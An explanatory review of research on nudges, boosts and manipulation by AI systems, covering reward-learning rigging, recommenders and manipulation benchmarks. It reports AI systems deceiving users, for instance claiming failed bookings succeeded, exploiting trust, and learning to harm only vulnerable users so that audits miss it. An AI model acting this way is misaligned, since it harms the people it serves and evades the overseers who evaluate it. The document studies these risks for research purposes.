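### How large the effects are

The jump from 49% to 86% is a poor guide to how well other nudges will work. *Nudges and Choice Architecture* notes that re-analyses of the research find smaller average effects and more publication bias than the famous cases suggest. Publication bias means that studies with striking results are more likely to be published.

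Publication bias can exaggerate an effect even if every study is honest. Suppose a nudge raises participation by 2 percentage points, and each study measures this with a standard error of 3 points. If journals print only positive results that are statistically significant, a study has to find an increase of at least about 6 points to be published. The published increases would then average about 7 points, more than three times the true effect.

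An average across all nudges also combines nudges with very different effects. In the basket game alone, a well-chosen default raised earnings by 14 points, while a random suggestion at the start had no effect. Some nudges can therefore work well even when the average effect is small, but a designer can't assume that a new one will. Testing it on a random half of users would show its effect where it will be used. Callaway and colleagues similarly assigned nudges to rounds at random, which makes their comparisons more trustworthy than a collection of selected successes, though their results still come from games played for small sums.

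### Deciding when to step in

One nudge can be enough when a person is choosing between baskets. Recovering from a shoulder injury takes weeks of unpleasant exercises, so a system that helps a patient has to decide when and how to step in. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) presents a system designed for situations like this.

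The system models the patient as someone who plans perfectly but discounts the future too steeply or finds the exercises too unpleasant. At each step it can do nothing, make exercising more appealing (with a badge, for example), or temporarily make the patient give more weight to the future. An app might shift that weight by asking the patient to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. The system earns a reward if the patient recovers, and loses some if the patient gives up or whenever it intervenes.

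A simplified version of the human model shows how the timing works. Suppose each exercise session costs the patient 1, recovery is worth 10 and giving up is worth nothing. With k sessions left and a discount factor of γ, carrying on is worth

10γ^k − (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.5, this is 1 with two sessions left and −0.5 with three, so the patient exercises only when two or fewer sessions remain. If an intervention raises γ to 0.8, they exercise when four or fewer remain. The system should therefore step in when three or four sessions remain, because with fewer left the patient will exercise anyway, and with more left the intervention won't persuade them.

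Nofshin and colleagues prove that, in their full model, the best plan always divides a patient's progress into these three periods, though some may be empty. If interventions are expensive, the system waits longer before intervening. Many more complicated models of the patient lead to the same kind of plan, so the system can often use the simple model and plan just as well. One uncomfortable consequence is that the system does nothing for patients who are too far from recovery for its interventions to work, and who would need stronger or longer-lasting help.

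The simple model also lets the system adapt quickly. In simulations, a standard learning method that made no assumptions about how people plan needed hundreds of attempts before it did better than chance. A real patient might have quit by then. The system with the simple model did best in 9 of 12 tests in which the simulated people differed slightly from its assumptions. Larger differences removed much of its advantage. With people who sometimes chose at random, it scored −7.2 on its sixth attempt, compared with −16.0 for the best alternative. When their choices were much more random, it scored −24.3 and the best alternative scored −23.4.

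Nofshin and colleagues have not tested the system with patients. Their model also leaves out habituation, the tendency of repeated messages to lose their effect. They say such a system should be used only with people who already have a long-term goal, and must not change that goal.

### Steering a partner

In a shared task, an AI agent can also influence people through its own actions. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this in Overcooked, the cooking game from Carroll and colleagues' experiments. Offline reinforcement learning trains agents on recordings of past behaviour, so they did not have to experiment on people or practise in a simulator.

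The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, then changed the rewards. In one kitchen, soup earned double if the human player delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter next to the human player and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup.

Nobody in the recordings had used this strategy, but players had performed its separate steps. Some had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down, and others had picked up a plate because it was nearby. Reinforcement learning can combine these steps. If a person with a plate within reach tends to serve the soup, the algorithm learns to value that situation and any action that leads to it, such as putting a plate near the person.

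A second agent also estimated its partner's current strategy. In two other kitchens, where soup made only with tomatoes earned double, this agent blocked its partner's way when the partner seemed to be heading for the onions. Once the partner switched to tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work.

Hong and colleagues tested the agents with ten people, over 30 games for each method and kitchen. The first agent earned more than agents that imitated the recorded players, and more than one trained by Strouse and colleagues' method. The second earned more than versions that ignored the partner's strategy. To check that the second agent's advantage came from influencing its partner, the researchers paired it and its competitors with a programmed partner that always chose onions. All of them did about equally well, so the advantage depended on having a partner who could change.

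With human partners, rewards were also much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. Hong and colleagues take this as further evidence of influence, although part of the increase may occur because the first soups take time to prepare.

Blocking someone's path takes away an option, if only for a moment, so it is not a nudge. Blocking helped here because tomato soup was worth more. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goal, such as a recommender system that wastes users' time, could use the same skill to make people's decisions worse. An agent that could speak might instead tell its partner about the tomato bonus, which would leave the person free to disagree.

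### Nudges and boosts

A boost improves a person's skill at deciding. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish boosts from nudges in seven ways, including what they target and how easily their effects reverse. Because a boost targets competence rather than behaviour, its effects should last, whereas people may go back to their old choices when a nudge ends.

The same theory can be used to change a task or to find a better way of thinking about it. Callaway and colleagues' algorithm assumes that people think in a particular way and changes what is easy for them to think about. The system in *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* leaves the task alone and uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that balances good decisions against mental effort. A second algorithm describes this strategy as a logical formula, which the system then translates into step-by-step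 instructions. In an earlier version, people had to use a flowchart to check every step they were considering, which was tedious.

The instructions stayed on screen while people decided, so their better results do not show that they could do as well without them. Lasting skill is harder to produce, because training on a simple task rarely helps with more complex real-world problems. Some AI tutors have taught skills that carried over to similar tasks. One praised people for each good planning step and made them wait after a bad one, with longer waits for worse mistakes. People who had used it also planned better in a different environment.

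Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, made independent skill the AI's explicit objective. Their coach teaches people to fly a racing drone in a simulator by mixing their commands with those of an expert AI pilot:

executed command = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

The expert takes over at λ = 1, and the learner flies alone at λ = 0. The learner wants to fly well now and would welcome more help. But the coach's objective is how well the learner would fly if the help stopped, so it sometimes reduces λ and lets the learner make a mistake they can learn from.

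The researchers trained the coach on simulated learners, which they modeled as noisily rational, with a rationality coefficient that rose with skill. A learner could improve after either a success or a failure, with probabilities that depended on their current skill. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach reduced lap times by an average of 27.9%, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches. Flying a drone is a motor skill, so the study does not show that the same approach would make people less present-biased or better at judging risks.

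Nudges and boosts can produce the same choice for different reasons. In experiments on a hypothetical recycled water programme, both automatic enrolment (a nudge) and a short educational video (a boost) greatly increased participation. The video also changed people's attitudes and intentions to match their choice, whereas some people who took part under automatic enrolment worried about the water and intended to protest against it. A designer who looked only at enrolment figures would miss this difference.

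People can also nudge themselves. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) propose teaching people how nudges work so that they can change their own surroundings, for example by keeping biscuits out of sight. The person then chooses both the goal and the method. However, someone unaware of their own present bias would see no need to do this.

### Why a planner might prefer to nudge

A planner may prefer a nudge even when a boost would be better for everyone today. Nudging leaves both methods available later, but if a boost removes the bias, the planner can no longer use that bias to steer the person. This matters if the planner expects its goals to differ from the person's in future.

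Suppose the planner and the person agree today, and a boost is worth 10 to the planner while a nudge is worth 8. There is a 50% chance that they will still agree tomorrow. If they do, the planner gets 10, because it can boost the person then if it hasn't already. If they disagree, the planner gets 6 by nudging a person who still has the bias, and nothing if the person has lost it. Over the two days, boosting today is worth 15 on average (10 + 0.5 × 10), while nudging today is worth 16 (8 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6). The planner nudges, although a boost would give both sides a better result today. With these numbers, nudging is better for the planner whenever the chance of disagreement is above one third.

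The planner could be a government, an employer or a company that runs an AI assistant. Its first nudge may be entirely helpful, so someone who judged each intervention separately would miss the problem. An objective like the one Wang and colleagues gave their coach would change the planner's incentive, because the planner would then gain when the person can manage without help.

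## When the same methods become manipulation

A planner can use the same human model to choose the default that most helps a user or, if its goals differ from the user's, the most profitable one. Suppose a company sells two phone plans. Plan A is worth 10 to a user and earns the company 1, while plan B is worth 6 and earns the company 4. One plan is already ticked on the order form, and the company's human model predicts that 80% of people will keep this default and 20% will switch to the other plan.

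| Default | Average value to the user | Average income for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Plan B | 6.8 | 3.4 |

With A as the default, users get 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 on average. A system designed to benefit users makes A the default, while one designed to maximise income makes B the default, even though both predict the same behaviour. Users without the bias choose A whichever option is the default.

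The stronger the bias, the more the choice of default matters. If people keep the default with probability q, changing it from A to B raises the seller's income by 3(2q − 1) and lowers the user's benefit by 4(2q − 1). At q = 0.8 the seller gains 1.8 and the user loses 2.4, while at q = 0.5 the default makes no difference to either. A system that maximized the sum of the seller's income and the user's benefit would choose A (10.8 against 10.2). It would switch to B if the user's benefit got less than about 43% of the weight.

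A more detailed human model could also make the practice harder to notice. If the company can tell who keeps defaults and who compares plans, it can tick B only for the people who will keep it. Customers who compare plans, who are also the most likely to complain, would see A ticked.

### Which kinds of influence count as manipulation

Most people would probably call it manipulation to make B the default to bring in income. Whether making A the default for the user's benefit is also manipulation depends on the definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible definitions by four ingredients: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

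A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise the reward it gets in training. This incentive doesn't always lead to manipulation, because the system may never discover the actions that would work. Manipulation can also occur without the incentive, since a language model can pick up manipulative ways of talking by imitating text from the internet.

Intent is harder to identify in a machine. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One possible test is to change the action's consequences and see whether the system adapts. If most customers began to reject whatever plan was ticked, a system that was planning to sell B would start ticking A. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would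 also count accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tried once at random.

Covertness is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change what they do or think. Susser and colleagues, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, argue that hidden influence is what mainly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that some manipulation is open, such as guilt-tripping.

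Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about the influence and accepts it is being persuaded, while someone who knows but doesn't accept it is being coerced. This distinction doesn't handle guilt trips very well, because the definition of coercion they cite leaves the target only one acceptable option, and the target of a guilt trip can usually still refuse. Covertness therefore seems more useful as a warning sign of manipulation than as a requirement for it.

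Whether an action causes harm depends on what its outcome is compared with. By one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Making B the default leaves the average user worse off than making A the default, but better off than having no phone plan at all. The same problem arises with a recommender system, because it is not obvious what a person's views would have been "without" it.

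Philosophers have also defined manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. A default that works through inertia does this regardless of who benefits. So do some forms of influence that few people would object to, such as a story that plays on the emotions.

| What the definition requires | A as default, to help users | B as default, to raise income |
|---|---|---|
| It bypasses the person's reasoning | Manipulation | Manipulation |
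| It deliberately uses a weakness | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| The person is unaware of it | Depends on what users know | Depends on what users know |
| It leaves the person worse off | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

Harm is the only test in the table that always separates the two defaults. A designer who wants to permit helpful nudges and forbid harmful ones therefore has to judge what is good for the user, which behaviour alone cannot settle. Some researchers avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, even though such a system would be useless if it had no influence.

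In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of harm. In their account, manipulation always does "process harm", because it bypasses a person's ability to reason, and it may also do "outcome harm" by leaving them worse off. They treat nudging separately, as a change to how choices are arranged. The boundary is not sharp, because they also say that manipulation can work by exploiting cognitive biases, and a nudge such as a default option can work the same way.

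### Manipulation that nobody designed

In the phone example, somebody decided to maximise income. A system can also learn to manipulate people when its designers only wanted it to be popular.

Recommender systems learn from clicks, views and shares, partly because these are easy to record. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that such records overrepresent quick emotional reactions, which are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. A system trained on these records learns to provoke quick reactions, without anyone having to program it to target outrage or envy. The reactions then become new training data, and the system shows people more of whatever provoked them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that leads people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have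 already spent time on it (the sunk cost fallacy).

Lerman proposes a mechanism but reports no new experiment to test it. The mechanism fits the fact that platforms have had to demote clickbait and angry posts, but those posts could also spread because of what people choose to publish and share. Outside researchers can rarely settle the question because they don't have access to the systems. Carroll and colleagues add that some platforms are considering optimising for long-term use instead of clicks, originally to reduce clickbait. This could make manipulation worse, since a system that plans over months has more opportunities to change a person's habits than one that plans only for the next click.

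Optimising for approval has a similar weakness. People can approve of an answer because it is good, because it flatters them or because they can't see what is wrong with it. Training a system only on their approval rewards all three kinds of answer alike.

### When a system takes every "yes" at face value

A system can end up manipulating people even if its designer leaves biases out of its model of humans so that it has nothing to exploit. Such a system assumes people are rational, so it doesn't recognise the effects of pressure.

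Suppose an assistant offers a subscription that 40% of people want. It is worth 5 to them and −5 to everyone else. If the assistant asks politely, only those who want it say yes. If it applies pressure, 90% say yes, including everyone who wants it. An assistant that assumes people are rational treats every yes as a true preference, so it counts a benefit of 5 each time.

| How the assistant asks | Share who say yes | Benefit, by the assistant's count | Real benefit |
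|---|---|---|---|
| Politely | 40% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| With pressure | 90% | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The assistant concludes that pressure makes people better off. In fact half of them now have a subscription they don't want.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised this problem for inverse reinforcement learning in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). His starkest example is a person who reports being very happy while somebody points a gun at them. An AI with a sensible model of humans would infer that the person is lying, whereas one that assumes humans are rational would infer that they enjoy being threatened.

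In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that he could not construct a consistent Bayesian system that behaved this way. If the assistant believes that a yes always reflects a preference the person already had, it must also believe that pressure can't produce a yes. It would expect 40% of people to agree however it asked, so it would have no reason to press them. Another commenter, jessicata, showed that the problem would arise if the assistant used one model to predict answers and an inconsistent one to interpret them, but said that nobody had proposed building a system like that.

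Armstrong answered that an assistant could avoid the inconsistency by inferring odder preferences. It could decide that people want the subscription if somebody has pressed them to take it, and don't want it otherwise. People's answers would then all be rational, and pressing them would still look to the assistant like a way to make them happy.

Christiano's objection is convincing for an ideal reasoner that assumes people's preferences are fixed in advance, but less so for systems that learn by trial and error. Such systems can apply pressure by chance and repeat it if it works, without having to predict that it will. If a separate reward model then scores the resulting approval as if it were sincere, the whole system has the inconsistency that jessicata described.

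Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general definition of the problem. They consider a system that is still learning its goal while it acts. The learning process is "riggable" if the system's own choices affect, on average, which goal it will end up with. In symbols, the process is unriggable only if

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π the system could follow. Here h is a possible history of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average reward function the system would infer from it. The assistant with the subscription fails this test, because the probability that it will conclude "this person wants it" is 0.4 if it asks politely and 0.9 if it doesn't.

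In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is assumed to be the easier way to earn rewards. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose their goal by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a riggable system may take actions certain to leave it worse off under every goal it is considering, just to influence which one it learns.

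Passing the test doesn't rule out manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse this goal, so that it gets its reward if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the goal, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, "uninfluenceable", which requires the goal to depend only on facts the system can't change.

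*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* argues that assistance games, which were meant to remove an AI's reason to deceive people, can still create one when they wrongly assume that people know their own values and act on them rationally. If the assistant can act first and change what the person pursues, it may do so whenever the new goal is easier to satisfy. Telling it to ignore goals that result from manipulation would help only if it could recognise manipulation, and if it could do that reliably, the problem would not have arisen.

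### Steering people without arguing with them

If someone changes their mind after talking to an AI system, the system did not necessarily exploit a bias. The phone seller's assistant might mention that plan B has better coverage in the user's area, which could be a good reason to switch even for an unbiased person. There is stronger evidence of exploitation when the system changes only something irrelevant to the person's goals, such as timing or the choice of default, and the evidence is stronger still if the effect disappears in people without the bias.

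The experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues come closest to this standard, because their systems gave players no arguments. In the game with two squares, the system steered players only by timing the rewards. It generally let them see the target square's rewards and scheduled the other square's rewards for times when they would probably miss them.

This depended on learning how people in particular respond. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a system against a standard learning algorithm, which it steered to the target 73% of the time. Against a simulation of human players, the same system's rate was only 58%, compared with 76% for the system trained for humans.

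In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The system could change the order of the symbols but not how many there were, and it had no information about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average with its order and 9.5 with a random one, a modest difference. The system had put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people's attention tends to slip.

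Dezfouli and colleagues used the third game to test what happens when only the AI's objective changes. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send some to an AI partner. The partner received triple the amount sent and decided how much to return. The researchers trained one model of how people play, then used it to train two partners, one to earn as much as possible and the other to end with equal earnings. If the person sent 10 units, for example, the partner received 30 and could return 10, which left both with 20.

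The selfish partner returned a lot in the early rounds, which encouraged people to send more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The fair partner also built trust early, but used it so that both sides did well. The selfish partner earned more than the fair partner or one that made random repayments, while the fair partner produced the smallest gap in earnings. As in the phone example, both partners relied on the same human model, but here they played with real people.

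These results don't show which biases the systems used. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the patterns in their human model as a generalisation of the traditional cognitive biases, and leave working out the connection to future research. Some of the behaviour may not be a mistake. Choosing the square that recently gave a reward, or trusting a partner who has repaid generously, is sensible unless someone is arranging the rewards and repayments to exploit this.

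An AI assistant can also exploit a group's trust. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students answer 25 trivia questions. After each question, team members divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer, and the team scored the points given to correct answers. The assistant was right 75% of the time for the first ten rounds. It then used a model of the team's trust to choose between right and wrong answers to try to lower the team's score.

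Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of trust. One was a formula from earlier research in which trust depends on how often each member has been right or wrong. The other was a small neural network trained on the teams' behaviour, which predicted their trust more accurately. Assistants using either model harmed the teams, and the one with the neural network was more dangerous. But the teams gave the assistant fewer points as it failed more often, so it couldn't keep misleading them without losing points. The task gives people quick and reliable feedback, which someone who takes bad financial or medical advice may not get for years.

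### Language models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated kinds of answers more likely and badly rated kinds less likely. The researchers did not give the language models a human model or tell them to manipulate anyone.

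The researchers began with a small model that had already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried four situations:

- Users in a therapy-style chat wanted support for a harmful plan and rated the model well if it encouraged them.
- Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had.
- Users were unsure whether to try something risky, and those who did so were in a better mood when they rated the rest of the chat.
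- Users with strong political views liked the model to agree with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four tasks. The model encouraged harmful plans, left out the drawbacks of risky ones and agreed with extreme opinions. In the booking task, it claimed the booking had gone through or tried to talk people out of the trip. Models with up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

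In a second version of the therapy-style chat, most users gave good ratings only to responsible answers. The others, whose backgrounds suggested they were easily led, still rewarded encouragement. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise its members and gave harmful answers only to them, much as the phone company ticks B only for people who will keep it.

Targeting of this kind is hard to detect. When 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98^50). Standard tests of flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the targeting model and the original.

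Attempts to fix the problem during training had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-style chats but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove conversations it classified as harmful. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and became more likely to discourage people from making one, which was harder for the second model to detect.

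When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for what one already wants to do. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is weak evidence about whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

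The experiment shows that training on approval can find a weakness if there is one. It can't show how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers wrote them into the simulated users. They also describe the risky-decision set-up as unrealistic. The four situations involve different kinds of weakness. Wanting agreement and judging advice by its immediate results are recognisable biases, but a false booking confirmation is a lie that even a perfectly rational person with the same information might believe.

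Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. The models had no information about those evaluators as individuals, whereas an assistant that remembers its users has personal details it could use to mislead them.

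### Tests with ten thousand people

The largest experiments on manipulation by a language model come from Google DeepMind. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a policy, how to divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. A third of them then read a set of cards that argued for one side. The others discussed the topic for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In one version, its instructions were to use manipulative techniques. In the other, they were only to pursue the goal, without deceiving people or making things up.

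Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model tried to manipulate people separately from whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. To count manipulation attempts, they had another language model look for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false claims of urgency. Afterwards, participants could take an action such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser, and could also commit part of their bonus payment to a donation, an investment or a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictional.

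In the policy studies, the only ones where the researchers counted cues, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one when it had instructions to manipulate. Without those instructions the share was 8.8%, so a hidden goal was enough to produce some manipulative behaviour. The effects on people did not follow the same pattern:

| Topic | Conversation compared with cards | Instructions to manipulate compared with the goal alone |
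|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed or strengthened their view and signed petitions; no clear effect on donations | No significant difference |
| Finance | More people changed or strengthened their view and invested their bonus | More people strengthened their view; no other significant difference |
| Health | More people changed sides, but only with instructions to manipulate; no clear effect on behaviour | More people changed sides |

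In the health studies, people who talked to the model without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. The cards were unusually effective there, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics.

More than tripling the number of manipulative responses therefore made no measurable difference to policy views. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while attacks on other groups and attempts to cast doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are correlations, and the causation may run in either direction. For example, the model might have appealed to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

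The comparison with the cards is good evidence that the model can persuade people but weaker evidence of manipulation, because a conversation also gives people more information, answers their questions and holds their attention. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. The comparison between the two sets of instructions isolates the manipulative techniques better, and it showed few effects. Neither comparison identifies a specific cognitive bias. People who changed their allocation did not necessarily make a mistake, since neither fund was right for everybody.

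Other research also suggests that much of a model's persuasiveness comes from the information it provides. Akbulut and colleagues cite a large study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual content affected persuasiveness more than tailoring the message to the individual did. But Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. If tailoring adds little, a detailed model of someone's biases may be less useful in an argument than it was in the games of Dezfouli and colleagues, where the systems could not use arguments.

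A persuasive system with a hidden goal can still be harmful. It can change people's minds with true but one-sided facts, which a definition based on hidden objectives would still count as manipulation. Results from one setting also may not apply in another. The effects in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues did not test highly personalised attempts at influence, or companionship or mental health conversations, where people may be more vulnerable.

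### Benchmarks with simulated victims

Studies with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use another language model in place of the person. For *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a user asks for help with something such as a purchase, a life decision or an emotional problem. The assistant also receives a private instruction to pursue an objective. They ran four-turn conversations with 13 models, and a language model scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

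Four models averaged above 30 out of a possible 150 for manipulation: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four also rank highly for general ability, but GPT-5.4 ranks with them and scored lower for manipulation, so capable models aren't necessarily manipulative. The most frequent strategies included flattering feedback and tactical deception. Flat denial of facts never appeared, perhaps because ordinary safety training already penalises it. DeepSeek-V3.2's behaviour also improved or worsened considerably depending on its instructions, which again shows how much the objective matters.

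These scores measure attempts to manipulate, and some of the strategies, such as fabrication, would work on people without any bias. The scoring model also read the assistant's private reasoning, which a real user would not see. To measure the effect on users, Yue and colleagues rated how well the simulated user kept their independent judgement. Across averages for each model and type of scenario, higher manipulation scores were strongly correlated with lower ratings for independent judgement (−0.89).

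With real people, Akbulut and colleagues found no such simple relationship between manipulative cues and success. The difference may be partly due to method, because averages hide variation between conversations, and versions of GPT-4o played the user and did the scoring in *CogManip*. Simulated people can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, manipulative cues became more frequent under both sets of instructions. Yue and colleagues' benchmark can therefore help developers compare what models attempt, but they have to test on people to learn whether the attempts work.

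## Rules and design choices meant to prevent manipulation

A phone company could stop its system from preselecting the most profitable plan by rewarding it for customer satisfaction instead of income. But this helps only if the system can't change what satisfies customers. For example, a video service that turns someone into a conspiracy theorist can then keep them satisfied by showing them more conspiracy videos.

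### Whose preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of planning to people whose preferences change. They add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they judge outcomes. An action by the AI can change θ as well as the state of the world, s:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

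Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the person may judge the same action differently before and after it changes them.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. Once they have convinced him, he rates each further one at +100. Over three steps, the total depends on which Bob does the judging:

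| Whose view counts | Conspiracy theories at every step | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original view | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's view at each step | 100 | 0 |
| Bob's final view | 300 | 0 |

Most people would side with the original Bob, but the numbers don't justify this. The same numbers would also describe a child who hates piano lessons and grows to love them, and many people approve of that kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure alone may not show which view should count.

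They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose:

| What the system tries to do | Main flaw |
|---|---|
| Satisfy the person at each moment, by their view at that moment | Changing the person pays if they are easier to satisfy afterwards |
| Satisfy their final view of everything that happened | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Satisfy their initial view throughout | Can hold them to views they would have outgrown |
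| Satisfy the views they would have developed without the system | Can't help them improve on those views, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Satisfy each moment's view without altering how their views develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Satisfy them at the next step only | Permits quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Satisfy one view that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that view, and pursuing it can still change the person |
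| Do at least as well as inaction by every view they could come to hold | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Training a language model on human ratings resembles the second objective, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. The seventh objective includes attempts to correct for cognitive biases. One example is the inference algorithm by Evans and colleagues, which treats undiscounted values as what a present-biased person really wants.

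The third objective can still lead a system to manipulate people, although it looks like the safest of the three. A system that serves only Bob's original view gains nothing by converting him to win his approval. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will win him back if he changes his mind. It can also deliberately change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial view pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

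Planning over a shorter period removes some incentives to manipulate and creates others. If the system is rewarded according to Bob's view at each step, converting him is rewarded only from the third step onwards, so a system that plans two steps ahead has no reason to prefer it. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system must plan further ahead to have a reason to avoid it.

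The last objective permits influence that every version of the person would welcome, such as good teaching. In Bob's case no such influence exists, because his two views disagree about everything the system could show him, so the system has to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are tiny, and in them the AI knows exactly how people's preferences change. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would.

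Several of the objectives rely on a comparison with what the person would have wanted without the AI. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that preferences can be separated from influence in this way. They review evidence that people often form a preference while being asked about it. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If no way of asking is neutral, a designer can't avoid influencing people and has to decide which influence is acceptable. The tests Kanwal and Tran suggest include whether people endorse a change in preference on reflection and whether the change rests on good evidence.

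*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) draws a similar line between legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI should follow, and illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change, which a record of the person's choices may not reveal. In practice, most systems don't make this distinction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim to satisfy whatever preferences they currently infer.

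### Penalties for changing what people want

A designer who can't say which changes are good can still make large ones expensive. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this in three steps:

1. Train a neural network on records of what a recommender offered and what users chose, so that it learns how preferences develop.
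2. Use the network to simulate how the same users would change under a new recommender.
3. Train the new recommender on a score that counts more than engagement.

The score adds up how well the recommendations suit three sets of preferences: the ones users have at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommender had offered items at random. The third set is meant to approximate how preferences change naturally.

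The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they had certain tastes. A recommender could therefore increase engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
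| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, a drop that a company dependent on advertising would notice. The combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but it was bound to rise because the penalised recommender was trained on that score. The result therefore shows that the method can limit shifts, but not that users would be better off.

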